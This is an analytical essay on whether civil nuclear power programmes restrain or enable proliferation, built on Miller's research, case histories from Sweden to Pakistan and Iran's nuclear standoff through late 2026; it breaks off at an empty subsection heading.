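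In the same article, Allison and Herzog warn that concealment may improve faster than detection. 3D printing could make centrifuge parts outside the reach of export controls, and language models could supply some of the expertise that a weapons programme now has to recruit. Companies develop these tools for commercial reasons, whereas inspectors tend to get new powers and equipment only after a crisis such as Iraq in 1991. Promising inspection software can also sit unused for years while governments argue about sovereignty and secrecy. In their simulations, Allison and Herzog subtract the world's ability to detect a programme from a proliferator's ability to hide one. They start with detection at 50 and concealment at 20 to represent a general belief that detectors are ahead. The simulations can therefore show what would follow if concealment improved faster, but they can't predict whether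 that will happen.

Better sensors should help most with sites that were already the easiest to find. Allison and Herzog say that thermal satellites can detect heat from reactors and enrichment plants, which may well be true of a large commercial enrichment plant. But a small hidden enrichment plant gives off about as much heat as a canteen, so an analyst would still need other evidence, such as a defector's report or a suspicious order for parts, to pick it out from thousands of similar buildings.

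## Countries held back by dependence on imported fuel and reactors

Finding a hidden weapons programme does little good unless other governments can penalise the country for continuing it. Miller's second reason why power reactors rarely lead to bombs is that countries with reactors have more to lose from sanctions, because suppliers can stop sending fuel, parts and engineers.

### From the choice of reactor to the threat of a cut-off

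A country starts to depend on others when its government chooses a light water reactor and imports the fuel rather than building an enrichment plant. In 2017 Miller counted only twelve countries that made fuel rods for light water reactors, compared with thirty-one that had nuclear energy programmes. This is a rough guide to dependence, because some of the other countries ran heavy water reactors and did not need these rods, and some of the twelve made them from uranium enriched abroad.

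Most reactors came from a few American, Chinese, French, Russian and South Korean firms. All five countries belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, as do eleven of the twelve countries that make fuel. If the members hold to their common terms, a country that loses one supplier for breaking its promises can't simply turn to another.

American officials saw early that supplying nuclear technology gave them influence over other countries' programmes. In a 1957 report, the National Security Council predicted that the American lead in civil nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards. Another government study, from May 1974, the month of India's nuclear test, listed "dependence on external supply" among the sources of American influence over foreign programmes. The Soviet Union controlled its clients' programmes similarly, supplying their fuel and taking it back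 after use so that the plutonium did not stay in the client countries.

A supplier can also write conditions into the sale. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, describes how the United States sought a veto over any Iranian reprocessing of American fuel. Iran rejected this in 1975. The Ford administration hesitated to insist, partly because the Shah planned to buy six to eight American reactors and could turn to France or West Germany instead. In August 1978, after Congress had hardened the American position, the two sides initialled a text containing the veto, but the Shah fell before they signed it.

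If a buyer breaks its promises, the supplier can stop deliveries. The effect may be slow, because nuclear fuel is compact. A large reactor uses about 20 tonnes a year, so a government that planned ahead could keep several years' supply in one building. A cut-off should therefore hurt most in a country still building its reactors, which needs foreign components and engineers as well as fuel. South Korea and Taiwan were in that position in the 1970s.

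In simplified form, a government that expects sanctions will start a weapons programme only if

B > q × C

Here B is the value the country puts on having the bomb, minus what the bomb costs to build, q is the chance that suppliers find out and act, and C is the damage they can do. Reactors raise C, and if Miller is right about detection, they raise q as well. Because the expected damage is q times C, even a very dependent country has little to fear if it expects its supplier to do nothing.

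### Sanctions that governments saw coming

Miller found that between 1945 and 2000, the United States imposed sanctions on countries pursuing nuclear weapons in 29% of the country-years with a power reactor running or under construction, and in 8.9% of those without one. The gap widens when he includes threats of sanctions. It remains statistically significant when he controls for whether the country was an American ally or adversary and for the sanctions laws that Congress passed from the mid-1970s.

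These figures measure how often countries faced sanctions, but not how much the sanctions hurt them. The United States also has fewer sanctions to impose on a country without reactors, because it has no nuclear trade to suspend, and this may explain part of the gap. American sanctions have a poor record of ending weapons programmes. Miller accepts this, but thinks that record hides their main effect.

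*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that leaders consider the risk of sanctions before they start a weapons programme. If the threat is credible, those whose countries depend heavily on the United States never start. Only governments that can withstand sanctions go ahead, so the countries that are sanctioned are the ones least likely to give in.

Suppose ten governments want nuclear weapons, and seven of them depend on American trade and protection. The threat of sanctions deters six of the seven. The other dependent country and the three that aren't dependent start weapons programmes, the United States sanctions all four, and only the dependent one gives up. Counting only the sanctions that were imposed gives a success rate of one in four, although the policy stopped seven of the ten governments.

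Miller dates the credible threat of sanctions to the late 1970s, when Congress wrote them into law, and argues that only insulated, inward-looking regimes have pursued weapons since then. He supports this with worldwide statistics from 1950 to 2000 and the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. Julia MacDonald, reviewing his later book in a roundtable for the scholarly forum ISSF, found his emphasis on American sanctions from the mid-1970s convincing.

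The NPT took effect in 1970, only a few years before the sanctions laws, and would also have reduced the number of new weapons programmes. With so few starts, it is hard to tell the two effects apart. Miller's measure of vulnerability also covers general economic and security dependence, so a country could count as vulnerable without having any reactors. The 2014 article is therefore better evidence that dependence in general restrains governments than that dependence on nuclear fuel does.

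His two findings are also slightly in tension. If reactors make a country vulnerable, and vulnerable countries don't start weapons programmes, then few countries with reactors should have started one and faced sanctions. One explanation is that some countries with reactors had other reasons not to give in. South Africa's leaders, for example, expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about the bomb. Another is that some governments started before they knew the threat was serious. Records of what officials said and did at the time are better evidence of whether fuel supplies influenced them.

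### Sweden

Sweden's planners designed a civil nuclear programme to yield plutonium, but it ended up making a bomb harder to build. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter 2019) traces the project to the weeks after Hiroshima, when the armed forces asked the defence research agency how Sweden might use the new technology. In 1947 the government set up a company, AB Atomenergi, to develop nuclear power. Two years later it was agreed that the company would build the reactors and a reprocessing plant while the agency researched the weapon. Parliament could decide later whether it wanted one. By 1955 the agency thought Sweden could make a bomb if it had the plutonium, and its scientists were planning for 100 tactical weapons.

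Sweden's planners wanted to avoid relying on foreign suppliers, especially the United States, which strictly controlled its nuclear exports, so they chose reactors that run on natural uranium, which Sweden had, and use heavy water to slow the neutrons. But Norway could not guarantee enough heavy water, and Sweden never built the heavy water plant it had planned at Ljungaverk in the north. The reactor at Ågesta, outside Stockholm, used heavy water from both Norway and the United States. Miller points out that using the American supply to make weapon plutonium would have violated the spirit of Sweden's cooperation agreement with Washington. Sweden also had no reprocessing plant, and its power programme was too small to justify one on civil grounds until 1975.

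At the end of the 1950s the United States lowered the price of enriched uranium, partly to steer other countries towards light water reactors. Buyers had to promise not to use the fuel for weapons. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that light water reactors would be cheaper than their own design, even though the plutonium would be less suitable for weapons and American inspectors would monitor it. Sweden's second heavy-water reactor, at Marviken, never operated. When Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968, it had most of what it needed for a bomb but lacked a reprocessing plant and a secure supply of heavy water.

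This looks like strong support for Miller's mechanism, but Swedish politics was moving in the same direction. Tage Erlander, prime minister from 1946 to 1969, at first favoured nuclear weapons. He began to have doubts by 1957, and in 1961 he told his foreign minister that weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable. That was two years before officials settled on light water reactors as the cheaper choice. His Social Democratic Party was badly split. In February 1956 two members of its board, Inga Thorsson and Ulla Lindström, left a meeting in protest as Erlander was persuading the others to postpone the decision. Public opinion then turned heavily against the bomb:

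| Swedish opinion on nuclear weapons | 1957 | 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 40% | 17% |
| Against | 36% | 69% |
| Unsure | 24% | 14% |

The armed forces lost interest too. The air force worried that a bomb would take funds from its new fighter, and the other services expected the air force to get most of the money for a bomb. Sweden had also come to rely on American missile technology, which gave Washington a second way to put pressure on it. In 1960 the National Security Council decided that the United States should be prepared to help neutral Sweden if the Soviet bloc attacked. Jonter found no evidence that Washington told the Swedish government about this decision, but Swedish military commanders seem to have concluded that the American nuclear umbrella covered their country.

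Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, names the conflict between civil and military goals as one reason among several for Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons, along with public opposition, American policy and stronger international norms. The domestic reasons best explain why no government ordered a bomb, but dependence on imports made a bomb much more expensive for any later government that wanted one. In 1955 Sweden could hope to get plutonium as a by-product of its electricity. By the mid-1960s it would have needed its own heavy water, a reprocessing plant with no civil purpose, and a willingness to anger the United States, which sold it cheap fuel.

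### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea both began building power reactors in the 1970s, shortly after they had started weapons programmes. According to Miller, the reactors mainly gave the United States a way to put pressure on both governments, by threatening their energy programmes, though the reactors could have provided cover for the weapons work.

Taiwan imported more than 80% of its energy, mostly as oil, and its government saw nuclear power as the way to reduce that dependence. American officials were already worried about its nuclear intentions. In November 1973 the US embassy reported that Taiwan's foreign minister had reaffirmed a decision not to acquire a reprocessing plant, but by late 1976 US officials were asking questions again and sending a team of nuclear specialists to Taiwan.

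In 1977 Taiwanese officials met to discuss how to answer American demands over Taiwan's nuclear programme. Most said Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. This is the most direct evidence in any of these cases, since the officials themselves gave fuel as their reason. Miller takes the account from a 2011 master's thesis by Alan Chang, so the original minutes would be useful.

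Miller says that US threats to abandon Taiwan's defence and cut off foreign aid also played a key role, so fuel may have been the easiest reason for officials to give in a meeting about nuclear policy. Miller dates the end of the weapons programme to the late 1970s, but Taiwan later resumed secret work, and the United States had to intervene again in 1988.

South Korea's interest in a bomb grew out of doubts about American protection. In 1969 President Nixon announced that allies should take more responsibility for their own defence, and in March 1970 Washington told President Park Chung-hee that it would cut its forces in the country from 63,000 troops to 42,000. In December 1974 Park decided to go ahead with a secret weapons programme. The next year his government negotiated with France for a pilot reprocessing plant.

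Senior American officials responded by threatening to end help for South Korea's civil nuclear programme and, more importantly in Cleary's view, to withdraw the remaining US troops. Canada threatened to block South Korea's purchase of power reactors unless it gave up reprocessing. In August 1975 the US defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told Park that a South Korean bomb would give the Soviet Union a justification for threatening South Korea with nuclear weapons. South Korea cancelled the French plant that December.

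Accounts differ on how much the threat to nuclear trade contributed. Daniel Drezner, a scholar of sanctions whom Miller quotes, thinks a cut-off would have "completely devastated" South Korea's plans for energy autonomy. Etel Solingen, who has compared nuclear choices across East Asia, thinks the economy might have stalled without American equipment and fuel after the oil crisis of 1973. Cleary gives more weight to the whole relationship, because the United States was also South Korea's largest trading partner, held much of its debt and defended it against the North. He doubts that the same approach would work on a country with weaker ties to the United States.

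Cleary is probably right that troops mattered more than fuel. But Park wanted the bomb because he feared that the Americans would leave, so threatening to withdraw troops could have strengthened his reasons for wanting it. Cutting off reactor fuel would hurt South Korea without making North Korea any more dangerous. Canada's role also suggests that threats to nuclear supply mattered, because Canada had no comparable garrison to withdraw and relied on reactor sales for its leverage. However, Canada made its threat alongside the American ones, so nobody can say what it would have achieved alone.

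Treaty commitments did less to restrain South Korea. It joined the NPT under American pressure in April 1975, four months after Park's secret decision, but kept negotiating for the French plant. Park and his advisers had seen Israel keep American support despite its weapons programme, and they hoped for the same treatment. This fits a claim that Miller bases partly on Taiwan in his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*. He argues that a credible threat of sanctions can stop a programme already under way if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated how likely sanctions were.

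Even here, the United States was not always firm. The Carter administration later let South Korea acquire a facility for examining used fuel, which can be used to imitate an important part of reprocessing. The administration objected late, and then asked only for a smaller version.

### Japan and West Germany

In Japan, the restraint came largely from domestic groups. The country began a large nuclear energy programme in the 1960s to reduce its dependence on imported energy. The political scientist Jacques Hymans describes how the nuclear industry and its allies in government became "veto players", groups that could block any change in nuclear policy. They wanted the programme to stay peaceful, partly to protect their foreign trade. Llewelyn Hughes, another political scientist, argues that they would oppose a weapons programme because it would probably end Japan's uranium imports. After North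 Korea's nuclear test in 2006, industry officials objected even to discussing a Japanese bomb, because the discussion might disrupt their plans for reprocessing used fuel.

Japan's nuclear energy establishment had reason to oppose a bomb, although Sagan listed such establishments among the groups that might gain from one. It had dozens of power stations to supply, and a bomb would have put its relationships with customers, lenders and foreign partners at risk.

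The evidence for Japan is mostly about what the industry would do if a government ever chose the bomb. Japan has not actively pursued one, so there is no record of its officials weighing weapons against fuel, as Taiwan's did at a meeting in 1977. By 2006 Japan had been a member of the NPT for thirty years, so the 2006 episode is a poor guide to why it first renounced weapons. Miller says that the American nuclear umbrella, public opposition and international norms all helped to restrain Japan, and that scholars can't easily separate their effects. He presents the energy programme as an additional restraint, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

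Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each went some way towards nuclear weapons even though they had an American security guarantee, as Ladha (2017) points out in *In the Shadow of the Umbrella*. South Korea did so partly because the guarantee had become less convincing. The United States therefore had to reassure these allies as well as threaten them.

West Germany promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil, began building its first power reactor in 1958, and joined the NPT in 1975. Miller thinks it might well have built a bomb without American pressure. He relies on a study by Gene Gerzhoy that attributes West Germany's restraint to "alliance coercion", so the case is better evidence that a military protector can restrain a country than that a fuel supplier can.

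The alliance gave Washington only partial control over West Germany. In 1975 Bonn agreed to sell Brazil between two and eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, the first sale to include the whole fuel cycle. President Ford and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, disliked the deal but did not raise it when they met Chancellor Helmut Schmidt in May, July and October that year. According to Cleary, they needed West Germany too much to risk a quarrel, and Kissinger chose not to use American troops in Europe as leverage. In the same year, American officials were threatening to pull troops out of South Korea over a single pilot plant. Bonn did accept IAEA safeguards on the sale to Brazil.

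### Why friendly countries are an easy test

Sweden, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were all allies or friends of the United States. Miller calls them easy cases for his argument because such countries were likely to give in to American pressure anyway. He says they show that the mechanism is plausible but do not prove it.

The four histories support a modest version of the claim that dependence on foreign suppliers held countries back. Taiwanese officials discussed their fuel supply when they decided how to respond to Washington, and Swedish engineers chose a cheaper reactor that removed their best source of plutonium. Dependence was therefore a factor in both countries' decisions, but none of the histories shows that it would have been enough without protection, public opposition or other American pressure.

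Later in the same article, Miller makes the bolder claim that Germany, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Sweden "arguably would have acquired nuclear weapons" without timely intelligence and American sanctions or threats. This is believable for South Korea, where the president had already decided to build a bomb, but much less so for Sweden, where by 1965 voters opposed the bomb by four to one and the prime minister had privately turned against it.

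A better test would be a country that depends on a supplier for its electricity but is not its friend or ally. Such countries are rare because, as Fuhrmann found, governments have mostly sold nuclear technology to their friends. The Soviet Union's clients in Eastern Europe also ran reactors on imported fuel without pursuing weapons, but Soviet troops may also have deterred them. The same government has usually supplied both fuel and protection, so more case histories of this kind won't separate the effects of the two.

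Dependence can also push a country towards the technology that suppliers most want to keep from it. In 1974 the United States stopped signing new contracts for enriched uranium. Brazil, which had already failed to get enrichment technology from the Americans, chose West Germany as its main supplier largely because the Germans were willing to provide an enrichment plant. A supplier's influence depends on being able to threaten a cut-off, but customers who expect one have a good civil reason to start enriching uranium themselves.

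## Countries whose civil programmes helped them towards the bomb

France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired nuclear weapons while they had power reactors running or under construction. Miller claims only that energy programmes rarely lead to weapons, so he doesn't treat these four as counterexamples. France made the material for its first weapons in gas-graphite reactors, India in a research reactor, and Pakistan and South Africa in enrichment plants. None of them used spent fuel from a light water power station. The restraints failed at facilities that foreign suppliers had less control over than a power station that runs on imported fuel.

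### France

French officials planned their first power reactors with weapons in mind. They chose a design that ran on natural uranium, with graphite to slow the neutrons and gas to cool the reactor. These reactors needed no fuel from abroad and made plutonium well suited to weapons, and France used them for both electricity and bombs.

The reactor's design mattered because weapon designers want plutonium that has spent only a short time in a reactor. Plutonium-239 that stays longer can absorb another neutron and become plutonium-240, which gives off neutrons that may set a bomb off too early. A country that wants weapon-grade plutonium therefore takes the fuel out after weeks or months instead of years. Operators have to shut down and open a light water reactor to do this, which inspectors would notice, but they can refuel many gas-graphite and heavy water reactors without shutting them down.

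France was already working towards a bomb when it began building power reactors. The reactors did not prompt the weapons programme, but they did provide the means, as the conventional view predicts, and no supplier had attached conditions to them. American analysts noticed the weapons programme and tended to overestimate its progress, yet the United States neither threatened nor imposed sanctions. Miller attributes this to France having tested its bomb in 1960, four years before China's first test pushed the United States into a firmer policy. France also had its own uranium and its own reactor design, so there was little that a nuclear embargo could have denied it.

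### India

The plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada donated and the United States supplied with heavy water. In *Iran's Nuclear Program*, Fuhrmann cites the reactor as an example of peaceful aid that helped a country towards the bomb. India had promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but did not have to accept international inspectors because Canada and India signed their agreement in 1956, a year before the IAEA was founded.

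CIRUS was a small reactor that produced 40 megawatts of heat. As a rule of thumb, a reactor of this kind makes about one gram of plutonium per megawatt of heat for each day it runs. If CIRUS ran two thirds of the time, it made nearly 10 kilograms a year. This is about a twentieth of what a large power station discharges, but still more than one significant quantity.

India extracted the plutonium for the test in a reprocessing plant it had built itself at Trombay, near Mumbai. It said it needed such plants for its energy programme, which was partly true, because Indian planners wanted later power reactors to run on plutonium. Miller correctly lists India among the countries whose energy programmes came before their weapons programmes, but India's power reactors did not supply the plutonium for the test. The case therefore supports Fuhrmann's warning about nuclear aid in general better than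 it supports a warning about power stations.

India's promise was also vague enough that its government could call the test a peaceful explosion, an idea the NPT endorsed at the time. Canada had told India in 1971 that it would regard any explosion as a breach of their agreement, and it suspended nuclear cooperation within days of the test and ended it for good in 1976. By then Indian engineers knew enough to finish the power reactors Canada had been helping them build, and later to build more of the same type, so Canada had no further influence.

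The United States was slower to act. It had supplied the power station at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, and kept sending it fuel after the test. India refused the inspections that the 1978 export law required, but President Carter approved two more fuel shipments in 1980.

### Pakistan

Pakistan's power reactor at Karachi, another Canadian heavy water model, ran under IAEA safeguards and did not provide the material for the country's bomb. Canada stopped supplying fuel in 1976, when Pakistan refused stricter terms. The reactor kept running because it used natural uranium and Pakistani engineers learned to make the fuel themselves.

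Pakistan produced its weapon material with centrifuges. In the early 1970s A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of which firms sold the parts. No government had approved this transfer, so it came with no conditions. Pakistan's own power reactor helped the weapons programme mainly by providing an excuse to build enrichment and reprocessing plants.

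Other suppliers disagreed about how to treat Pakistan. France had agreed to sell it a reprocessing plant but withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. China helped it with sensitive technology and, according to Miller, in the early 1980s gave it enough highly enriched uranium for a few bombs. With China's help, Pakistan could do without its other suppliers.

By April 1979 the United States knew enough about Pakistan's enrichment plant to cut off aid over it. Miller reports that American analysts generally judged Pakistan's progress correctly or overestimated it, though Bollfrass disputes this on the basis of archival work.

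In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Pakistan became the main route for American weapons to the Afghan resistance, and in 1981 Congress let President Reagan waive the sanctions and resume aid. The aid continued through most of the decade in which Pakistan developed its bomb. In 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush would not certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and the aid stopped again.

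Miller attributes the waivers for both India and Pakistan to conflicting geopolitical priorities, and the dates support him. Pakistan did not give up enrichment between 1979 and 1981, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States wanted Pakistan's help. The invasion also helped India, because Carter did not want a quarrel over reactor fuel to push it closer to Moscow. Both waivers were defensible given the priorities of many American officials, who thought that resisting the Soviet Union mattered more than stopping one more country from getting the bomb. But Pakistan's waiver let it keep both its centrifuges and its aid.

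### South Africa

South Africa used its energy programme to justify the enrichment plant that made the material for its weapons. It had large uranium deposits and planned to build power stations, so enriching uranium at home was a plausible business. South Africa had not joined the NPT and had developed the enrichment process itself, so it could keep inspectors out of the plant. American conditions covered the research reactor and fuel that the United States had supplied, but could not cover what South African scientists had learned from their American training.

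American intelligence mostly underestimated South Africa's weapons programme. The Soviet Union made the most important discovery in 1977, when it spotted preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert and alerted Washington. Pressure from several governments made South Africa abandon the test site, but it continued to enrich uranium. The suppliers were divided here too, with the United States withholding fuel for South Africa's first nuclear power station while France was building it.

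From the mid-1970s South Africa faced American and multilateral sanctions, but these were also a protest against apartheid, so its leaders concluded that giving up the bomb would not get the sanctions lifted. Sanctions discourage a weapons programme only to the extent that ending it would leave the country better off, and South Africa's leaders thought they had little to lose by continuing. The country dismantled its six weapons around 1990, as the Cold War and apartheid were ending, and joined the NPT in 1991.

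Miller's argument that energy programmes lead to timely detection gets less support from these four cases than he suggests. Only France is a clear success for detection. The Americans mostly underestimated South Africa, India's test came without warning, and researchers disagree about Pakistan. Miller argues more convincingly that sanctions had little effect in all four cases and that restraint depends heavily on the threat of costly ones.

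### Iran's open and hidden programmes

Iran's nuclear programme began with American help. Between 1957 and 1979 the United States supplied a research reactor in Tehran, enriched uranium to fuel it, and shielded rooms called hot cells in which workers can separate plutonium. Fuhrmann says Washington wanted to strengthen its alliance with the Shah and influence Iran's policy on oil prices. All the aid was for civil use, but between 1988 and 1992 Iran secretly experimented with separating plutonium from uranium it had irradiated in the Tehran reactor.

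The power station at Bushehr in Iran has a better record. West German engineers began building it and Russia eventually finished it. Russia supplies the fuel and takes it back after use, which leaves Iran with no civil need to reprocess spent fuel and little need to enrich uranium.

Iran argued that it couldn't rely on foreign fuel. It had some grounds, since the United States had stopped supplying the Tehran reactor after the revolution. But Iran built its enrichment plants in secret. The first, at Natanz, became public in 2002. In September 2009 Iran admitted to the IAEA that a new plant existed, and a few days later the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was building it inside a mountain at Fordow.

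Fordow's size was suspicious in itself. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, and each of Iran's early machines delivered roughly one separative work unit a year. At that rate, Fordow would have needed 50 years to enrich one year's fuel for the Bushehr reactor, but less than two years to enrich natural uranium into enough weapon-grade material for one implosion bomb.

### The 2015 agreement and its collapse

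In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions, and the United States and Europe later added much harsher ones. Miller points out that these led Iran to negotiate largely because Washington had persuaded or forced other countries to take part. The sanctions also went far beyond nuclear trade. Iran had one power reactor and large reserves of oil and gas, so cutting off its nuclear fuel would not have hurt it much.

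In July 2015 Iran agreed to wider inspections and limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride gas, and run about 5,000 of its early centrifuges. China and Russia joined the United States, Britain, France and Germany in the agreement.

The agreement allowed Iran to hold gas containing about 203 kilograms of uranium, less than a third of the 690 kilograms needed at that enrichment level for one implosion bomb. By the separative work formula, making the same bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,050 units of work, which 5,000 machines would have needed about a year to do. That matches the warning time the American negotiators said they wanted. The agreement therefore left Iran with an enrichment industry, but one too small to produce a bomb before other governments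 could respond.

The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within them for another year and then began to break them. From 2021 it enriched uranium to 60%, and it is the only country without nuclear weapons to have done so, according to the IAEA. It also cut back the monitoring. Inspectors use cameras, seals and visits to keep an unbroken record, known as "continuity of knowledge". Crisis Group quotes the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, as warning that his confidence in maintaining it had declined significantly and that questions about four undeclared sites remained open after two years.

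### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which inspectors had spent years investigating (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and the United States soon joined in.

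In twelve days the two countries destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. They argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon, while the IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme (Murphy, 2026, *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). Both statements could be true, because a country that enriches uranium to 60% can get close to a bomb without deciding to build one.

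The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the bombing began. That is enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's measure, or about eleven implosion weapons by the separative work formula. Enriching the whole stock to 93% would take about 1,500 separative work units. Before the strikes, Iran's plants could in theory have done this in six to nine days, though in practice they would have taken longer.

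The surviving stock also makes a small hidden plant more dangerous. Enriching 60% material into enough uranium for one bomb takes only about 130 units of work, so a plant that delivers 1,000 units a year could do it in seven weeks. Nobody outside Iran knows how much of the stock survived, but the IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site.

### Inspections and treaty membership in late 2026

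Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in late June 2025, complaining that the agency had not condemned the attacks, as Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume (IAEA, 2025). Later that month, Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the 2015 agreement to bring back UN sanctions. On 20 October, a senior Iranian official said that Iran had cancelled the Cairo deal, according to JNS, a news agency. Inspectors still visited many of the undamaged sites that autumn.

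On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but by November the two sides had not reached a settlement, and Iran had still not let inspectors into any of the bombed plants. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only Bushehr in the third quarter of the year.

According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the IAEA reported on 13 November that it can't conclude that Iran has not diverted nuclear material, and that it has lost track of both the uranium enriched to 60% and 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. The agency also doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

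None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb. Grossi said in October that he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair the bombed plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. In late November an American research institute reported rapid construction at an underground site between Natanz and Isfahan. The institute did not know the site's purpose but said it could not rule out a nuclear one, according to The Times of Israel's *US think tank says Iran rapidly building underground facility* (2026).

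The governments that negotiated the 2015 agreement now disagree over Iran. In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic, because Russia and China voted against it and can veto any new sanctions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع* reports that in November the two countries joined Iran in a statement that tied inspections to an end to hostilities and guarantees against further attacks.

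Iran is still a member of the NPT. The Assembly of Experts, an influential clerical body, has called for Iran to leave, and several members of parliament want it to build weapons, but the leadership has not made a final decision, according to Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice*. A senior lawmaker said on 23 November that parliament had withdrawal bills ready and would pass one quickly if the leadership asked, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. The treaty requires three months' notice, so other governments would get some warning of a formal exit, but they might get no warning of secret enrichment.

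### Did the civil programme expose the weapons effort?

Iran's case partly supports Miller's argument about detection. Once Natanz was public knowledge, inspectors had a legal right to visit Iran's declared plants, and before June 2025 they did so almost daily. They could report Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium to the nearest tenth of a kilogram. They also found traces of uranium at sites Iran had not declared. Bushehr is the only site they still visit, perhaps because Russia has its own interest in a power station it built and fuels.

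But opponents and intelligence agencies exposed the centrifuges without any lead from the power reactor. The reprocessing experiments fit Miller's argument less well, because they used a foreign-supplied reactor under safeguards. The civil programme also helped Iran defend the plants once others had found them, because Iran could say that a country with a power station needs fuel.

Other governments knew in detail what Iran was enriching, but could not agree on what it intended or what to do about it. Iran's mission to the IAEA now argues that attackers could use what inspectors learn to choose targets, according to The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial very hostile to Iran. The editorial replies that openness is the best protection against attack. That is less convincing because Israel and the United States bombed plants that inspectors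 were visiting almost every day. Iran had invited suspicion by enriching far beyond its civil needs, but other governments may still conclude that admitting inspectors won't keep them safe.

### Five conditions for restraint

These histories differ from those of South Korea, Taiwan and Sweden in ways that the earlier inequality, B > q × C, can help to organise. There q was the chance that suppliers find out and act, which combines two separate chances. Writing d for the chance that they find out in time and e for the chance that they then act, a government goes ahead only if

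B > d × e × C

B is still the net value of the bomb and C the damage that suppliers can do. Because d, e and C are multiplied together, one very low value can make the product small even if the others are high. Suppose that suppliers were 90% likely to discover Pakistan's work in the 1980s but only 10% likely to punish it if they did. The chance of both would be 9%, so good intelligence would have achieved very little.

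Each part of the inequality suggests a condition. A separate dangerous step, such as reprocessing, makes a bomb more expensive and gives inspectors something to look for. The terms d and e correspond to detection and the will to enforce. C depends on whether the country still needs outside supplies and whether it can switch suppliers.

| Condition for restraint | Where it held | Where it was missing |
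|---|---|---|
| A dangerous step separable from civil use | South Korea and Taiwan, which ran power reactors without a reprocessing plant | France, whose reactors served both purposes |
| Timely detection | South Korea in 1975 | South Africa, and Iran before 2002 |
| Continuing dependence on outside supply | Taiwan in 1977 | France, and India once it could build its own reactors |
| Suppliers who act together | The United States and Canada towards South Korea | China's help to Pakistan, and the split over Iran in 2026 |
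| Suppliers willing to enforce at a cost to other aims | The United States, which risked its alliance with South Korea | The United States towards Pakistan in the 1980s |

This list is based on fewer than ten countries, and nobody has tested it on others. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so a list chosen after the outcomes are known will fit so few cases fairly easily. The conditions also overlap, because a supplier that values its customer as an ally is less likely to look hard for violations or punish them.

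Not all five conditions are necessary, either. Japan has reprocessed its own fuel without building a bomb, and Sweden gave up its weapons plans before any supplier had to carry out a threat. The conditions can also change. Iran faced fairly united suppliers in 2015 but divided ones in 2026.

A weak desire for weapons may explain much of the pattern. If B is close to zero or negative, a government will not seek a bomb even when nobody is watching and no supplier would object. This is probably true of most countries that have run power reactors without seeking a bomb, so their record is little evidence of whether the conditions work. The useful evidence comes from governments that sought a bomb and then stopped. Among the countries compared here, only South Korea and Taiwan clearly stopped under outside pressure, and both relied on the United States for their defence as well as their fuel.

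## Countries that keep the option open, and the changed reactor market

Miller's study counts only weapons programmes and finished weapons, so a country that builds an enrichment plant and stops there is recorded the same way as one that never built anything. Such a country has nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb fairly quickly. If power reactors often lead to latency, his reassuring result leaves out part of the risk. His data also come largely from decades when the United States dominated the reactor trade, which it no longer does.

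### Enrichment and reprocessing without a bomb

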